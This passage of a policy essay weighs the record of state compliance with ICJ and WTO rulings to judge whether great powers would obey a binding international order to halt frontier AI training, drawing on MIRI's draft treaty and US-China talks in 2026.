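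The evidence supports Allison on the cases that matter most to great powers, but not his suggestion that his rule has no exceptions. Great powers often comply when their interest in a case is limited, sometimes even when they dislike the ruling. When a vital interest is involved, the stakes explain their behaviour so well that binding force adds little to the explanation.

### Is a state that stays away likely to refuse?

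A state's refusal to appear in court is one of the best early signs that it will reject the ruling, and outsiders can see it months or years before the judgment. Webb quotes Paulson's finding that willingness to appear "relates directly to compliance". In the table, great powers stayed away from all or part of the proceedings in six cases and promptly complied in none. Iceland, Iran and Kenya behaved similarly.

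Governments probably stay away from hearings because they already intend to reject an unfavourable ruling. Taking part would make it harder to claim later that the judges had no authority. Persuading such a government to attend would not necessarily change its mind. Some governments also change tactics during a case. Venezuela stayed away from the first hearings on its dispute with Guyana and later took part, but still said it would not recognise any decision.

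Appearing in court is also a weak guarantee of compliance. The great powers took part in the other 13 rulings in the table and complied in seven. In the two high-stakes cases among these, over Crimea and over sanctions on Iran, they did not fulfil the order's purpose. Colombia and Myanmar argued their cases to the end and then rejected much of the result. Every case that a great power stayed away from had high stakes, so the table cannot show whether appearing has any effect of its own.

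### What binding force costs

Governments have more reason to leave a body that issues binding rulings than one whose recommendations they can ignore. France withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction half a year after the order on its nuclear tests, and the United States did so after it failed to stop Nicaragua's case. Colombia and Kenya also withdrew from the Court's jurisdiction because of disputes over their sea boundaries. In October 2018 the ICJ ordered the United States to keep its renewed sanctions on Iran from blocking food, medicine and parts for civil aircraft. The same day, the American government announced it was ending the 1955 treaty with Iran that had given the Court jurisdiction. It also left a protocol that let other states sue it over diplomatic relations, after Palestine had used that protocol to challenge the American embassy's move to Jerusalem.

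Britain, by contrast, stayed within the Court's jurisdiction after the Chagos advisory opinion, which it could reject without breaking a duty to comply. One comparison is weak evidence, and the United States has left non-judicial bodies too. But an exit also removes the court's power over future, unrelated disputes, so a court can lose much more from an exit than from a single refusal to comply.

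Other governments keep their commitments but narrow them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain for failing to negotiate in good faith about nuclear disarmament. Britain won in 2016, when the judges split eight to eight and the president's casting vote ended the case before it reached the main question. Four months later Britain rewrote its general declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members had also accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Since they are very unlikely to do so, Britain has in practice kept such disputes out of the Court. China excluded military activities and sea boundaries from compulsory settlement under the Law of the Sea Convention ten years before the South China Sea award. Some governments avoid commitments altogether. The United States never joined that convention,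 and under George W. Bush it "un-signed" the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, according to The Japan Times' *How to avoid war in the South China Sea* (2016).

Judges may also become more cautious. The Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' disarmament case against Britain because it found that the two states had no dispute when the case was filed, and it applied a stricter test for a dispute than it usually had. Webb reports that Llamzon speculated that much of the improvement in compliance since 1986 may have come from the Court taking more care about its own jurisdiction after *Nicaragua*. If he is right, part of the improvement is a selection effect, because the judges avoided some of the rulings that states would have refused to obey.

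Some judges have called for more caution with interim orders. According to Saengkrai and Yüksel, John Dugard did so in 2002, a year after the Court declared these orders binding. In 2025 the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, told the UN's International Law Commission that states should not request interim orders as a litigation tactic. Stricter judges can protect a court's authority, but they also turn away some states that needed help.

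States still use the Court despite these drawbacks. Garay and colleagues report that it typically handled one or two cases a year in the 1970s and now handles twenty to thirty. Most of the states involved are not great powers. But for a rule that needs every powerful state to take part, the number of participants matters as much as the compliance rate. Suppose 100 states would accept a system that issues recommendations, and half of them would follow a recommendation that went against them. If making the rulings binding raised compliance to 60 percent but reduced membership to 80, only 48 states would comply instead of 50. The result would be worse still if the 20 states that stayed out were the most powerful.

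## What does the record suggest about a binding order to halt AI training?

A great power that wanted to keep training its most advanced AI systems would probably refuse a binding order to stop, as great powers have in other cases that involved their security. Compliance would be more likely if the United States and China both wanted a halt and mainly needed assurance that the other would stop too. Their statements in late 2026 suggest that they have not reached that point.

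To issue a halt order, an international body would first have to find that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. States would then have to stop training systems beyond that level. No existing body has this power, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create something close to it.

### Who would decide, and what would follow a breach?

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training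 it. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Much of the halt would therefore begin with the treaty itself, before any finding.

Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A technical body would monitor these runs and could order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs if a model showed worrying capabilities. In an emergency, its director could also change the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it.

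The council would initially consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. A pause order would be formally binding, but either country could veto an order against itself.

A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then find a violation, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The council could not find China or the United States in breach without that state's consent, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto the enforcement of an ICJ judgment against itself.

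The draft partly makes up for this by letting any party take protective actions as a last resort, on credible evidence and subject to later review by the council. It justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A strike on another nuclear power's data centres could also start a war that most governments would do almost anything to avoid, so the threat may not be credible against the two states that matter most.

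MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the training limits from an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article IV* of that version let an international agency pause training and had it share information about declared runs only if it found a violation. The 2026 version passes all such information to the US and Chinese governments, which makes it look less like a court and more like an arms control deal between two rivals.

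Other proposals are less demanding than a general halt. *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would require strict oversight and audits above a certain amount of computation. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. Such agents could keep a government from violating a treaty by accident or through a subordinate, but a government that had decided not to comply could use other agents.

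### What are governments discussing?

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but none of these proposals amounts to an order to halt AI training.

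The United States and China have taken smaller steps. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

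President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more cooperative result, but also that Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that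 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### How would a halt order compare with past rulings?

| Feature | Closest precedent | What it suggests for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | France continued its atmospheric nuclear tests despite the ICJ's 1973 order | Refusal |
| Ease of verification | A few UN observers confirmed Libya's withdrawal from the Aouzou Strip | Compliance at large data centres, less in research |
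| Reversibility | China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, then drove them away again | Compliance that may not last |
| Reciprocity | Burkina Faso and Mali kept a ceasefire after the ICJ's 1986 order | Compliance |
| Need for domestic legislation | President Bush wanted to carry out *Avena*, but Congress passed no law | Failure, unless the laws already exist |
| Private actors | Influential industries delayed compliance with WTO rulings | Delay |
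| Speed | Arizona executed Walter LaGrand on the day the ICJ told the United States to prevent it | Failure, unless officials can act at once |

The strategic value of AI is the strongest reason to expect states not to comply. France gave up atmospheric nuclear tests only when it could continue testing underground, and a halt to AI training would leave states no equivalent way to keep advancing. They would still give up less than if they abandoned AI altogether, because the MIRI draft would let them keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, for example for medicine.

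Verification is easier than one might expect, at least at first, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The MIRI draft would require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years on those 16 chips. But according to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, the same chips could match the capability of today's 10²⁴ run in about nine days.

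The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. Inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews, audits and whistleblowers, which is much harder than counting chips. Similarly, outsiders in Bakassi could check the troop withdrawal more easily than the treatment of residents.

A government can restart a paused training run far more easily than it can retake a province, which makes a halt easier to accept but also easier to abandon. But a breach may be impossible to undo if the resulting system is as dangerous as MIRI fears, and sanctions like the WTO's would then come too late. Governments may also hesitate to accept a halt with no clear end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear which conditions should determine when such limits are relaxed.

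Most international rulings require only the loser to give something up. An order to halt AI training would restrain both rivals, so each would benefit from the other's halt. That is probably the best reason to expect compliance, but mutual restraint did not stop the clashes in Bakassi after the ICJ ordered both Cameroon and Nigeria to cease fire.

In the United States, private companies train the leading models, so the government would need legal power to stop them. The MIRI draft obliges each state to penalise banned research and to pass any laws this requires. The United States would do well to pass such laws before any order arrives, because WTO rulings often stalled in Congress. Not all the companies would lobby against a halt. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times'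 *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

States often take years to carry out a ruling, which is far too slow for an order to halt AI training. They have released detained fishing boats much faster, but they gave up little by complying with those orders. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after both the United States and China had agreed to the inspection.

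### Would the great powers treat a halt as a threat or a signal?

Suppose Norland and Sudmark are the only states able to train the most advanced AI. Each gets 10 points if both stop, 4 if both continue, and 0 if it stops alone. If continuing alone is worth 8, each prefers to stop when it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A public finding that AI has become too dangerous could give both governments that confidence, because each would know that the other had heard it too. Boundary rulings can work the same way.

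If continuing alone is worth 12, each government does better by continuing to train, whatever the other does. A finding, binding or not, then changes neither government's choice, and the case looks like *Nicaragua* or the French nuclear tests. Inspections could still help. If Sudmark would discover within days that Norland had resumed training, and would then resume too, Norland could not expect to stay ahead for long. The value of cheating would fall from 12 towards the 4 points that each gets when both continue.

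Leaders are likely to see a halt as a threat to their security if they think that they can control superintelligence, that the first to build it will gain a lasting advantage, or that a rival could cheat unnoticed. They are more likely to treat a finding as a useful signal if they believe that superintelligence would endanger them no matter who built it, and if they can check quickly that others have stopped. They must also be able to keep other countries from catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

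A government could also accept the danger and still reject the treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much less complete case that a treaty is the best way to prevent a catastrophe, and that states need it now, than it does for the danger itself.

The American position currently fits the security reading. Trump has cited leadership in AI as his reason for resisting new guardrails, and US export controls on chips are meant to keep China behind. China's calls for coordination are more compatible with a halt, but China has given up nothing for them so far. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

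### Should the finding be binding?

A binding finding, which no government could dismiss as merely advisory, would give a willing president a legal duty to cite when companies or legislators objected. If the necessary laws were already in place, it could also trigger them automatically.

States would probably accept a binding order only if the treaty included vetoes and easy exits. MIRI's researchers proposed a veto for both great powers before any negotiation had begun, because they thought no agreement could work without both powers. With a veto, the order would bind almost everyone except the two states whose training matters most. Without one, an unwelcome order could lead one of them to leave the treaty, as France and the United States left the ICJ's general jurisdiction over unwelcome cases. The Court kept working after those exits, but a halt would probably collapse if either power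 left, since the other would have little reason to keep its own training halted.

A body that only made recommendations would be easier to join, and it might warn earlier because each warning would commit governments to less. But its influence could come too slowly. The advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands helped persuade Britain to negotiate, but that took more than three years, and companies can train several generations of AI models in that time.

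Negotiators could also write binding numerical limits into the treaty and have experts decide only whether someone had crossed them. The rule for resolving disagreements between the great powers and the experts would then matter a great deal. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change to the limits lapses unless both powers approve it. A rule like the WTO's would keep the change in force unless both rejected it, so neither could cancel it alone.

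A great power could still get around such a rule, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Either power could do the same under the MIRI draft, because both must agree on who directs the technical body.

If negotiators can win only a few concessions from Washington and Beijing, they should probably prioritize inspections over binding findings. If both governments wanted to halt training, they could act on a recommendation as long as each could inspect the other's data centres. If either wanted to continue, a legal duty alone would be unlikely to stop it.
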